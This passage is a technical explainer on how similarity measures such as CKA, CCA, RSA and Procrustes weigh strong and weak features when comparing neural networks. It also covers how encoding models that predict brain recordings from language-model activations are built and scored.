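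These results support the claim that squared error is a poor guide to what matters, but they don't show that the new dictionaries recover specific weak features. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along the entries of output-trained autoencoders, they found that this affected the model's predictions no more strongly than using the entries of standard ones. The new loss is also an average over the training text, so a feature that the model needs for one input in a thousand has very little effect on the loss, however important the feature is for that input. An output-trained dictionary can therefore fail on unusual inputs for the same reason as the transformers that Friedman and colleagues simplified.

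Analysts can look for such failures in what a simplification discards. Holmström and colleagues trained a probe for language identity on the discarded components. When nobody knows which feature might be missing, it is better to start with the inputs on which the original and simplified models' outputs differ most. If those inputs have something in common, such as an unusual sentence structure, analysts can probe for that candidate feature in the discarded components and then test it with an intervention.

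## Comparing the representations of two networks

Two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights usually don't have matching units. A property that one network encodes in a single unit may be spread over fifty units in the other. To compare the networks, researchers run both on the same inputs and calculate a *similarity measure*, a number for how alike the two sets of activations are. Every measure ignores certain differences, and the choice of which to ignore determines whether a weakly represented feature affects the result.

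### The measures and the differences they ignore

Let $X$ be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each unit, and with each column's average subtracted from its entries. Let $Y$ be the corresponding table for the other network, which may have a different number of units. $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

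*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) correlates the distances between pairs of inputs in one network with the same distances in the other:

$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\left(\lVert h^X_i - h^X_j\rVert,\; \lVert h^Y_i - h^Y_j\rVert\right)$$

Here $h^X_i$ is the first network's vector for input $i$. Rotating all the vectors leaves the distances unchanged, so RSA doesn't require matching the units of one network to those of the other. Researchers also use squared distances, cosine distances and rank correlations.

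*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares dot products instead of distances. With $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, the formula in *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) is equivalent to

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

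where $\langle K, L\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The result lies between 0 and 1. This is the linear version. Others replace the dot product with a nonlinear function, such as one that falls off quickly with distance.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions are left. The sum of the squared correlations, $\sum_i \rho_i^2$, is roughly the number of dimensions the networks share. Because the weights can be any size, a faint signal counts as much as a strong one.

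The *Procrustes distance* measures how much difference remains after rotating or reflecting one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible:

$$d^2 = \min_{R^\top R = I}\lVert X - YR\rVert^2$$

If one network has fewer units, the analyst can add columns of zeros to its table. *Geometric Stability* (2026) first rescales both tables so that $\lVert X\rVert = \lVert Y\rVert = 1$, then converts the distance $d$ into a similarity, $1 - d^2/2$.

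*Linear regression* predicts one network's activations from the other's:

$$R^2_{X\to Y} = 1 - \frac{\min_W\lVert Y - XW\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

As with feature strength, researchers calculate the score on new inputs. The score depends on which network is used to predict the other. A network that contains everything in a second network, plus much else, predicts the second perfectly, but the second predicts it poorly.

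*Soft matching* is the strictest of these comparisons, because it pairs up single units. If $x_i$ is the column for unit $i$ in one network and $y_j$ the column for unit $j$ in the other, the distance is

$$d^2 = \min_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert^2$$

$P_{ij}$ is the amount of unit $i$ assigned to unit $j$. Within each network, every unit has the same total assignment, so the method also works when the networks differ in size.

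| Measure | Differences it ignores | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, linear CKA | rotation, overall scale | Do both networks spread the inputs out in the same way? |
| Procrustes similarity | rotation, overall scale | Could one network's activity be a rotated copy of the other's? |
| CCA | any invertible linear transformation | How many dimensions do the networks share, however faint? |
| Linear regression | any invertible linear transformation of the predictor | Does one network contain what the other does? |
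| Soft matching | the order of the units | Do single units respond alike? |

### One example, several answers

Network A has the same layer as before, $3s\,u + t\,v$, but $s = \pm1$ is now an easy feature and $t = \pm1$ a hard one. Network B contains only the easy feature ($3s\,u$), and network C only the hard one ($t\,v$). Network D contains both, with the strengths reversed ($s\,u + 3t\,v$). The directions $u$ and $v$ can differ between networks. If A and D both have an output for each feature, they compute the same function.

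For independent features like these, each shared feature contributes the product of its two variances to the numerator of CKA. For A and D this gives

$$\text{CKA}(A, D) = \frac{9\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 9}{\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2 + 9^2}} = \frac{18}{82} \approx 0.22.$$

The other measures give quite different pictures of the same four networks:

| | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
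| Procrustes similarity | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| CCA, sum of squared correlations | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $R^2$ for predicting A from the other network | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

According to CKA, A is nearly identical to a network that lacks half of A's computation, and quite different from one that performs all of it. Procrustes similarity ranks the networks in the same order, but with smaller differences between them, because it multiplies amplitudes rather than variances. Of the measures here, only CCA and regression put A closest to D.

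*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) makes the reason visible by writing CCA and CKA in the same form. Let $M_{ia}$ be the squared overlap between principal component $i$ of one network and component $a$ of the other, across the inputs. CCA adds up all the overlaps. CKA adds them up too, but multiplies each by the variances $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_a$ of the two components:

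$$\text{CCA} = \sum_{i,a} M_{ia}, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,a}\lambda_i\,\mu_a\,M_{ia}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_a\mu_a^2}}$$

So the linking assumption that variance signals importance is built into CKA twice, once for each network.

CCA and regression avoid this problem only when there is no noise. Suppose every direction in B and D also has noise with a variance of 1. The best prediction of A from D then recovers half of the variance due to $s$ and nine tenths of the variance due to $t$, for an $R^2$ of $(9\cdot 0.5 + 1\cdot 0.9)/10 = 0.54$. Predicting A from B gives $9\cdot 0.9/10 = 0.81$, so the network with only the easy feature again looks closer to A. CCA also becomes unstable when some components are much weaker than others. The usual remedy, SVCCA, keeps only each network's strongest components before running CCA, so it discards weak features, as PCA does.

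### Why some measures agree

Agreement between RSA and CKA is little extra evidence, because the two measures are closely related. The squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$, and subtracting the row and column averages from the table of squared distances leaves only $-2K$. RSA on squared distances therefore uses the same information as CKA. For the four networks above, this version of RSA also gives 0.99, 0.11 and 0.22 if all combinations of $s$ and $t$ are equally common in a large set of inputs.

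CKA and CCA can also both be interpreted as comparing the outputs of linear readouts from the two networks. Suppose a task assigns a random target number to each input, and let $z$ be the list of targets. A crude linear readout weights each unit by how strongly it varies with the target, so its weights are $X^\top z$ and its outputs are $XX^\top z = Kz$. The same kind of readout from the other network outputs $Lz$. Averaged over random tasks, the dot product of the two sets of outputs is the numerator of CKA, $\langle K, L\rangle$. If we instead train the readouts by least squares, which compensates for weak signals, the average is $\sum_i\rho_i^2$.

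Both measures therefore reflect how well readouts from the two networks would agree, averaged over all possible tasks. With CKA, the readout relies on strong features, while with CCA it can amplify any feature, however weak. Neither measure gives extra weight to the task the networks perform, so two networks can score high because they both represent properties that neither uses.

### RSA on trained networks

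Lampinen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the biases in trained networks are large enough to cause such errors. They compared MLPs trained on both an easy and a hard feature with MLPs trained on only one of them. According to RSA, the networks that computed both features were very similar to those that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one, which is the same pattern as in networks A, B and C. The networks trained only on the hard feature did not even look particularly similar to each other, although they had learned the same task.

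In a larger comparison, Lampinen and colleagues trained MLPs on pairs of features of varying difficulty, with five networks for each pair. RSA should have given the highest scores to networks trained on the same pair, and intermediate scores to networks with one feature in common. But two networks that both computed hard features (whether an odd number of inputs are on, for two separate sets of inputs) looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple linear features.

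The researchers used Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to variance, then repeated the analysis with cosine distance and got qualitatively similar results. This is unsurprising because cosine distance removes differences in length between whole vectors but not differences in strength between features. In the layer $3s\,u + t\,v$, for example, all four vectors have length $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine distances are their squared Euclidean distances divided by 20.

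The hard-task networks also have low similarity because networks can encode a nonlinear feature in different ways. For example, the two exclusive-or (XOR) networks in the earlier table have a linear CKA of only 0.20 with each other if the four input pairs are equally common. Each has a higher CKA, 0.63, with a third network that copies $X$ and $Y$ into two units without computing XOR.

Boosting weak signals, as CCA does, doesn't solve this. CCA gives a sum of 1 for all three pairs of networks. The two XOR networks share one of their two dimensions, the XOR value, while each shares a different dimension with the copying network, such as the sum $X + Y$. CCA counts a shared dimension the same way whether it is the answer or a by-product, so the analyst has to look at the outputs or intervene to find out which it is.

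### Equal function with different representations

Braun and colleagues worked out how far this freedom extends in linear networks with one hidden layer. They described all the weights that solve a task with the smallest possible error, then calculated which hidden representations these weights allow. One task was to take a random code for each of several items and report the item's position in a tree of categories. In one perfect solution, the items' hidden vectors traced the outline of an elephant. The distances between these vectors were highly structured, but the structure was unrelated to the tree.

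The similarities between items' representations become informative only under further restrictions. In the smallest-weight networks described earlier, the training data determine these similarities, but the similarities reflect both the tree and the arbitrary codes of the inputs. If a network's activations and readout weights are instead as small as possible, the training data still determine the similarities, which now increase with the items' closeness in the tree. In both cases, the vectors can still rotate freely, so two networks may have identical similarities but very different units.

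In a shorter version of the study, Braun and colleagues moved pairs of networks randomly through the set of perfect solutions and compared them along the way. The RSA similarity between unrestricted networks that computed different functions was statistically significant at some points and not at others. Linear regression also failed to show reliably whether two networks computed the same function. An unrestricted network could predict the activity of a network with minimal weights even when the two computed different functions, probably because it retained much information about the input that its own task did not require. A network with minimal weights predicted an unrestricted one poorly even when both computed the same function.

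These results show only that such solutions exist, and ordinary training doesn't pick solutions at random. Braun and colleagues use the results to explain why researchers so often find similar representations. Only solutions tied to the task are robust to noise in the weights, so brains and trained networks may both tend toward them. Similar representations would then reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared function.

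### Testing the measures

Testing a similarity measure requires cases where the right answer is known independently. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) built such cases from differences in networks' behaviour. A good measure should respond when the experimenter deletes directions that the network's accuracy depends on, and respond less to differences that come only from the random starting weights. It should also distinguish between networks that perform differently on unfamiliar kinds of input. CKA and CCA often did poorly on these tests, while the Procrustes distance did consistently well. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) adds that the best CCA variant in these benchmarks weights the correlations by their importance to the representation, and that Procrustes outperformed even this variant.

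Ding and colleagues explain the result by considering two networks that differ only in how strongly they represent the same directions. The Procrustes distance is then the sum of the squared differences between the amplitudes. CKA depends on products of squared amplitudes, so moderate differences hardly affect it. CCA doesn't depend on the amplitudes at all, so it gives the same score whether they change slightly or drastically. In the toy example, deleting the hard feature from A turns it into B. This lowers CKA from 1 to 0.99 and the Procrustes similarity from 1 to 0.95. The drop in Procrustes similarity is easier to detect, but it is still small given that A has lost half of its computation.

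*ReSi* (2024), a larger benchmark, evaluates similarity measures on the last hidden layers of networks for images, text and graphs. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), it covers 14 architectures and seven datasets, with ten networks trained from different random seeds in each setting. For each of the 45 pairs of networks in a setting, the benchmark calculates their similarity and a difference in their behaviour, such as the gap in accuracy or the divergence between their predicted probabilities. It then checks whether the two quantities rank the pairs in the same order. *From Layers to Networks* compares its own measures with 24 existing ones on this benchmark and reports that performance depends strongly on the task. A measure's success on one kind of network is therefore only weak evidence that it will work on another.

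If networks that behave the same can have different representations, using behaviour as the standard also penalises measures that correctly detect an internal difference between two equally accurate networks. These benchmarks are useful for showing which measures track behaviour in ordinary trained networks, but a measure that tracked behaviour perfectly would add nothing to a direct comparison of the outputs.

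Other errors come from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated representations get positive CKA scores, and that these grow with the ratio of units to inputs. If each network has $d$ independent units with equal variance, the expected score for two unrelated networks is roughly

$$\frac{d/n}{1 + d/n}.$$

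With 1,024 inputs, the similarity score expected by chance is about 0.33 for networks with 512 units and 0.80 for networks with 4,096. Real activations are correlated, which reduces the effect, but wide networks still score as more alike than narrow ones simply because they are wide. Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which for two 32-layer networks is the highest of 1,024.

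The remedy is to destroy the correspondence between the inputs and see what score remains. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of $Y$ many times, so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other, and recalculate the similarity $s$. With $\tau$ for the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

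A study that reports the highest score over all pairs of layers also has to take the highest score over all pairs for each shuffle. In simulations with unrelated data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width and depth.

Calibration does not correct for representation bias, though. Shuffling tests whether two networks have anything in common, so a single strong shared feature is enough for a high calibrated score. The massive activations of language models are also enough. If two models both have activations as large as LLaMA2-7B's at the first token of the same passage, and their ordinary activations are spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, that token alone pushes CKA above 0.99, even if the models represent every other token in unrelated ways.

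### Evidence that networks converge

Despite this freedom, independently trained networks often learn similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and texts as shadows of the same world.

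Some of the evidence comes from *model stitching*, in which researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers through a small trained connection. Huh and colleagues recount that when Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) stitched a network trained on objects to one trained on scenes, the result performed well, and that early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Stitching tests whether the later layers can use the information they receive, so a weak feature counts to the extent that the output depends on it. As in any search for a transformation, the connection must be simple, because a complex one could make up for differences between the networks by doing some of the processing itself.

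For their own experiments, Huh and colleagues used a measure based on nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, one finds the $k$ inputs with the most similar vectors in each network, $N^X_k(i)$ and $N^Y_k(i)$, and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other than those that performed badly. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. But the highest agreement score was only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. Huh and colleagues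 left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and simplicity bias leads networks that could fit the data in many ways to the same simple fit. They also prove convergence in an idealised case where pictures and texts both preserve all the information about the underlying events. Networks that learn which observations occur close together then learn the same similarities from either source. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and they found that longer captions improved the agreement between vision and language networks.

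### Reassessments in 2026

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with shuffled baselines for 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, and measured the correlation between each similarity score and the language models' ability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more similar in which inputs are close to each other, but not in how the inputs are arranged overall.

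*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores the sizes of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores sizes. It connects all $n$ inputs with the shortest possible network of $n-1$ links and counts the links that two models share. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance on this measure as well. Scores on both the local and global measures fell sharply when the distances themselves also had to match. At a setting where a 10% mismatch reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, the local measure kept 39% of its original value and the global one 35%. The trend towards more agreement in larger models also flattened.

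The new measure may be less global than You and colleagues suggest. The shortest network always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure overlaps with the local one by construction. This may partly explain why the two correlate at 0.97 across the model pairs. The finding about distances doesn't depend on this.

The neighbourhood size $k$ determines whether a weak feature affects a nearest-neighbour comparison. Take networks A, B and D again, with many inputs and ties broken at random. If $k$ is a quarter of the inputs, each input's neighbours in both A and D are those with the same values of $s$ and $t$, so A and D agree perfectly, while A and B score 0.5. If $k$ is half of the inputs, the neighbours in A are those with the same $s$ and the neighbours in D are those with the same $t$. A and D then score 0.5, which is chance level, and A and B agree perfectly.

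Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the original experiment measured only coarse structure. It used ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs, about 1% of the collection, and in such a small collection the nearest picture to a car may just be another vehicle. They kept the test pictures but added up to 15 million others to choose neighbours from. The agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for one. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection. Pairs of models for the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the drop.

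The trend between ability and agreement also looks weaker in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models in the original setup. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' own average did. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

To find out what vision and language models share, Koepke and colleagues compared them using photographs from a thousand categories and detailed captions. Between a vision model and a language model, linear CKA was 83 to 92% as high as between two vision models, but RSA was only 51 to 58% as high. Their RSA used rank correlations, which depend on the full ordering of the distances, while CKA mostly reflects the few strongest directions. When they kept only the strongest components of each model, RSA peaked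 at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Adding the weaker components kept improving each model's match to its own complete representation, so those components were not just noise.

### Shared constraints or shared easy features

One interpretation of these findings is that networks converge because they have to solve the same tasks in the same world. If Braun and colleagues are right, robust solutions also have to reflect the task. On this view, high similarity between two networks' representations is evidence that the networks work in similar ways, even in ways that nobody has tested.

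The other interpretation is that networks share their easy features. Nearly every network that learns from pictures or texts picks up broad categories, and if these dominate the variance, most measures will give high scores even to networks whose subtler features all differ. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this could be why such different models often seem equally similar to the brain. The effect occurs in the controlled MLPs, and the peak at three components is what one would expect if it also occurs in large models. But a coarse feature isn't necessarily easy to compute, and nobody has measured how difficult the shared components are.

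The strongest evidence that networks share more than broad categories comes from models trained on the same kind of data. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models from different families order the captions within a single category, and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. These models therefore share fine distinctions too, but they also have similar architectures and overlapping training texts, which could produce the same agreement without any convergence towards a common model of reality.

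The two interpretations are partly compatible. Huh and colleagues count simplicity bias among the causes of convergence, so a shared preference for easy features is one of the constraints. The interpretations differ over whether the measured similarity supports conclusions about the rest of the computation. That inference fails completely for networks B and C, since B is nearly identical to A but doesn't compute $t$, and C looks unrelated to A but computes a feature that A also needs. An analyst who wants to draw this inference about real models can remove the strongest shared components from both, compare what is left, and judge the result against the agreement between two models of the same kind after the same procedure.

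## Predicting brain recordings from a language model, step by step

An encoding model uses linear regression to predict a brain recording from a language model's activations for the same text:

$$y_i \approx w\cdot h_i$$

Here $w$ contains the fitted weights, $h_i$ is the model's activation vector for stimulus $i$, and $y_i$ is the response at one place in the brain. A stimulus may be a word, a sentence or a few seconds of a story. Researchers fit separate weights for each electrode or voxel (a small block of the brain measured by fMRI). The brain score measures how well these weights predict responses that were not used to fit them.

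The most influential study of this kind, *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. To get from the text to a final score, researchers make a series of technical choices, most of which can favour some features or models over others.

### The stimuli and the recordings

Schrimpf and colleagues used three existing datasets, named after the first author and year of the original studies:

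| Dataset | Recording | People | Text | Responses to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in 168 short passages, read one sentence at a time | one per sentence, in 13,553 voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | ECoG | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read one word at a time | one per word (416 words), at 97 electrodes |
| Blank2014 | fMRI | 5 | eight spoken stories of about five minutes | one every two seconds (1,317 in all), in 60 regions |

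Pereira2018 combines two experiments, one with 384 sentences and nine participants and one with 243 sentences and six participants. Participants saw every sentence three times, and the dataset contains the average of the three responses. Schrimpf and colleagues gave this dataset the most weight because its recordings were the most reliable.

A feature can help predict responses only if it varies across the stimuli. All sentences in Fedorenko2016 have eight words, so sentence length can't help predict the responses to them. The passages in Pereira2018 have at most four sentences, so a model gains little from being able to follow a long story.

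The choice of brain areas also matters. Schrimpf and colleagues kept only areas that responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonwords in a separate test. *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025) objects that this test finds areas with a high response to sentences in general, while an encoding model needs responses that differ from one sentence to the next. The selected areas do respond differently to different sentences, but other studies have found many well-predicted voxels outside them, so a score for these areas doesn't describe the whole brain's response to language.

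### Context and pooling

A language model's activations for a sentence depend on the text before it, so researchers have to decide how much of that text to include. For Pereira2018, they usually include the earlier sentences of the same passage. Schrimpf and colleagues accidentally also included sentences from other passages on the same topic, which the participants had not just read. According to a note in their code repository, *neural nlp*, correcting the error barely changed the scores.

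The model produces one vector per token, but Pereira2018 has only one response per sentence. Researchers therefore *pool* the vectors by taking the last one, the average or the sum. Each method favours different information:

- The last token of each sentence in Pereira2018 is a full stop. In a unidirectional model such as GPT-2, where each token can only draw on earlier ones, this is the one position that can reflect the whole sentence. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, every position can, so the full stop has no special reason to summarise the sentence.
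- Averaging favours features that are present throughout the sentence. If a model encodes the topic at all twelve tokens of a sentence but the subject's number at only one, averaging leaves the topic at full strength and reduces the number signal to a twelfth of its amplitude, or $1/144$ of its variance.
- Summing dilutes the number signal relative to the topic in the same way, but also adds information about length. If every token's vector contains a constant component of length 10, the sum contains a component of length 80 for eight tokens and 120 for twelve.

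These differences are large enough to change the result of a comparison between models. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) compared unidirectional with bidirectional transformers on Pereira2018. The unidirectional model predicted the brain recordings significantly better in 51.1% of the comparisons when using the last token, but in fewer than 10% when using averages or sums.

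### The delay of the blood-flow signal

The blood response in fMRI is slow, so Schrimpf and colleagues predicted each scan in Blank2014 from the words participants had heard about four seconds earlier. A fixed delay is simple, but it favours features that change slowly. If the true delay in some region is six seconds, the words used for the prediction differ from the ones that caused the response, but the topic is probably still the same.

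A more flexible method is to include several copies of the activations in the regression, each with a different delay, and fit the best combination for each voxel. This requires more data, because with four delays the 1,600 activations in a layer of GPT2-XL (the largest version of GPT-2) become 6,400 predictors.

The other two datasets need no such shift at this stage. For Pereira2018, the standard preprocessing fits the expected shape of the blood response to each sentence and keeps the size of the fitted response. ECoG has no blood-flow delay, so Fedorenko2016 contains the average activity while each word was on the screen.

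### Ridge regression and weak features

With five-fold testing, about 307 of the 384 sentences in the larger Pereira2018 experiment are available to fit 1,600 weights. Ordinary least squares, which only minimises the squared error, can then usually reproduce the training data exactly, including the noise. Schrimpf and colleagues used it anyway, which is possible because the software can pick the smallest of the many sets of weights that fit perfectly. Most researchers use *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty for large weights:

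$$\min_w\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w\cdot h_i)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The penalty $\alpha$ makes the predictions less sensitive to noise, but it treats strong and weak features differently. For uncorrelated directions, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight on a direction of variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \alpha}.$$

In the layer $h = 3s\,u + t\,v$, subject number $s$ contributes a variance of 9 and the question feature $t$ contributes a variance of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, ridge regression keeps 90% of the weight on subject number and 50% on the question feature.

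Suppose a voxel responds equally to both, with $y = s + t$. Least squares finds weights of $\tfrac13$ and 1, which compensate for the difference in strength. Ridge regression shrinks them to 0.3 and 0.5, so it predicts $0.9s + 0.5t$. A researcher interpreting this prediction would conclude that the voxel responds almost twice as strongly to subject number. With $\alpha = 9$, the prediction becomes $0.5s + 0.1t$, and the apparent ratio is five to one.

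The right penalty depends on the noise, so researchers usually set aside part of the training data and choose the penalty that predicts it best. Noisier recordings lead to a larger penalty and more distortion, and brain recordings are noisy. Ridge regression in effect assumes that all directions deserve weights of similar size, and therefore, again, that directions with more variance in the model are more important for explaining the brain's response. If the brain and the model share an imbalance between features, this assumption is correct and improves the predictions.

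Researchers usually standardise each activation first. As with cosine similarity, this doesn't equalise features that are spread over many units. The averages and standard deviations should come from the training data alone, because otherwise information about the test set leaks into the training. The open review criticised the preprint by Hadidi and colleagues for computing them from all the data, and in the published version they come from the training set.

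### A separate penalty for each group

A single penalty works especially badly when a researcher combines a whole layer with a simple predictor such as sentence length. Suppose the layer's strongest component has a variance of 400, sentence length has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A penalty of 100, which might suit the layer, keeps 80% of the weight on that component but only 1% of the weight on sentence length. The regression then underestimates how much of the response sentence length can explain.

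*Banded ridge regression* gives each group of predictors its own penalty:

$$\min_{w_1,\,w_2}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w_1\cdot a_i - w_2\cdot b_i)^2 + \alpha_1\lVert w_1\rVert^2 + \alpha_2\lVert w_2\rVert^2$$

For example, $a_i$ might be the activations and $b_i$ the sentence length. With $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, the regression keeps 91% of the weight on sentence length, whatever penalty the layer needs. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, explain that changing the scale of a group has the same effect. If all the values in a group are halved, its weights must double to give the same predictions, which makes the penalty on them four times as large.

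Researchers use banded ridge mainly to control for simple explanations. Some fMRI studies put the number of words per scan, the speech sounds and an indicator for silence in one group of features, and the language model's features in another. They can then measure how much the language model's features add to the prediction.

The method doesn't help a weak feature inside the language model, because the whole layer normally counts as one group. Putting $u$ and $v$ in separate groups and setting $\alpha_2 = \tfrac19$ for the question feature would keep 90% of its weight too, but this requires finding the feature's direction first. Each added group also makes the search for good penalties much harder. Feghhi and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random combinations of scales and note that the approach works poorly with many groups.

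### Choosing a layer

Researchers typically fit a separate encoding model for each layer and report the best one. As with probes, the best of many scores is partly due to luck, so this favours models with many layers, such as GPT2-XL, which has 48. Schrimpf and colleagues checked their choice of layer on separate data. Hadidi and colleagues chose it on the test data, to match the original study, but also tried 48 settings for their simple comparison models. They got nearly identical results when they chose on separate data instead.

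Antonello and Huth (2024) recount in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that many studies have found the highest brain scores near the middle of a model, while the last layers are best at predicting the next word. If brain scores were high mainly because the brain also predicts the next word, one might expect the last layers to have the highest scores.

### Scoring predictions on new data

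Schrimpf and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of the stimuli, predicted the responses to the other 20%, and repeated this five times with different test sets. Hadidi and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that the results depended heavily on how stimuli were assigned to the training and test sets.

Their measure of success was the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Hadidi and colleagues also used the *out-of-sample* $R^2$,

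$$R^2_{\text{oos}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y_{\text{train}})^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ is the average response in the training data. Like the measure of feature strength, it can fall below zero.

Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If a voxel responds only to the question feature ($y = t$) and ridge regression predicts $0.5t$, the correlation is 1, but the out-of-sample $R^2$ is 0.75. A model that predicts $2t$ also has a correlation of 1, but its $R^2$ is 0. An encoding model with a badly chosen penalty can therefore score better on correlation than on $R^2$. Correlation is suitable for testing only whether responses rise and fall as predicted, but $R^2$ is easier to use for dividing the explained variance between groups of predictors.

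Neither measure shows whether the weights are right. For the voxel with $y = s + t$ and the prediction $0.9s + 0.5t$, the correlation is 0.96 and $R^2$ is 0.87, although the fitted model weights $s$ almost twice as heavily as $t$ when the two should be equal.

### Averaging over voxels

The last step combines thousands of scores into one. Schrimpf and colleagues took the median over each participant's voxels and then the median over participants, while Hadidi and colleagues used means. Medians and means can rank models differently. Suppose model 1 has a correlation of 0.1 in every voxel, and model 2 has a correlation of 0.5 in 40% of the voxels and 0 in the rest. Model 1 has the higher median (0.1 versus 0), but model 2 has the higher mean (0.2 versus 0.1).

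Both kinds of average favour features that many voxels respond to. If adding a feature raises $R^2$ by 0.2 in 5% of the voxels and leaves it unchanged in the rest, the mean rises by only 0.01 and the median may not change. Maps of individual voxels would show the increase.

Noisy voxels often have negative $R^2$ values, and some researchers replace these with zero before averaging. This can make a useless model look informative. If its $R^2$ is 0.02 in half of the voxels and −0.02 in the other half, the average is 0, but replacing the negative values raises it to 0.01. This increase matters because the average for GPT2-XL on Pereira2018 was only about 0.03 in the study by Feghhi and colleagues, who used this replacement. The open review described the replacement as fairly aggressive and noted that negative values can reveal faults in the analysis. In their published paper, Hadidi and colleagues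 apply it only to each participant's average.

### What Schrimpf and colleagues found and inferred

Schrimpf and colleagues divided each score by a *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best score any model could reach. On this scale, GPT2-XL scored close to 100% on Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016, but 32% on Blank2014. They describe the best models as explaining nearly all of the explainable variance in responses to sentences, whereas earlier models had typically explained at most 30 to 50%.

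These percentages are ratios of correlations. The ceilings were correlations of 0.32 for Pereira2018, 0.17 for Fedorenko2016 and 0.20 for Blank2014. A score of 100% on Pereira2018 means a correlation of about 0.32, which explains roughly a tenth of the total variance. Measured by variance explained, a score of 32% on Blank2014 would be about 10% of the ceiling.

Models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles also tended to have higher brain scores. The correlation across models averaged 0.44 over the three datasets, though it wasn't significant for Fedorenko2016 alone. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or follows from another, showed no such relationship. Models that were better at next-word prediction also tended to predict people's reading times better, with a correlation of 0.67.

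Models with random weights also scored surprisingly well. Untrained GPT2-XL reached about 51% of the ceiling on average. Training improved the scores of the 43 models by 53% on average. Most of the improvement was on Pereira2018, and training sometimes lowered scores on the other two datasets. Using a random vector for each word, with as many dimensions as GPT2-XL's activations but no transformer, gave scores below 15%, so having many predictors was not enough to score well.

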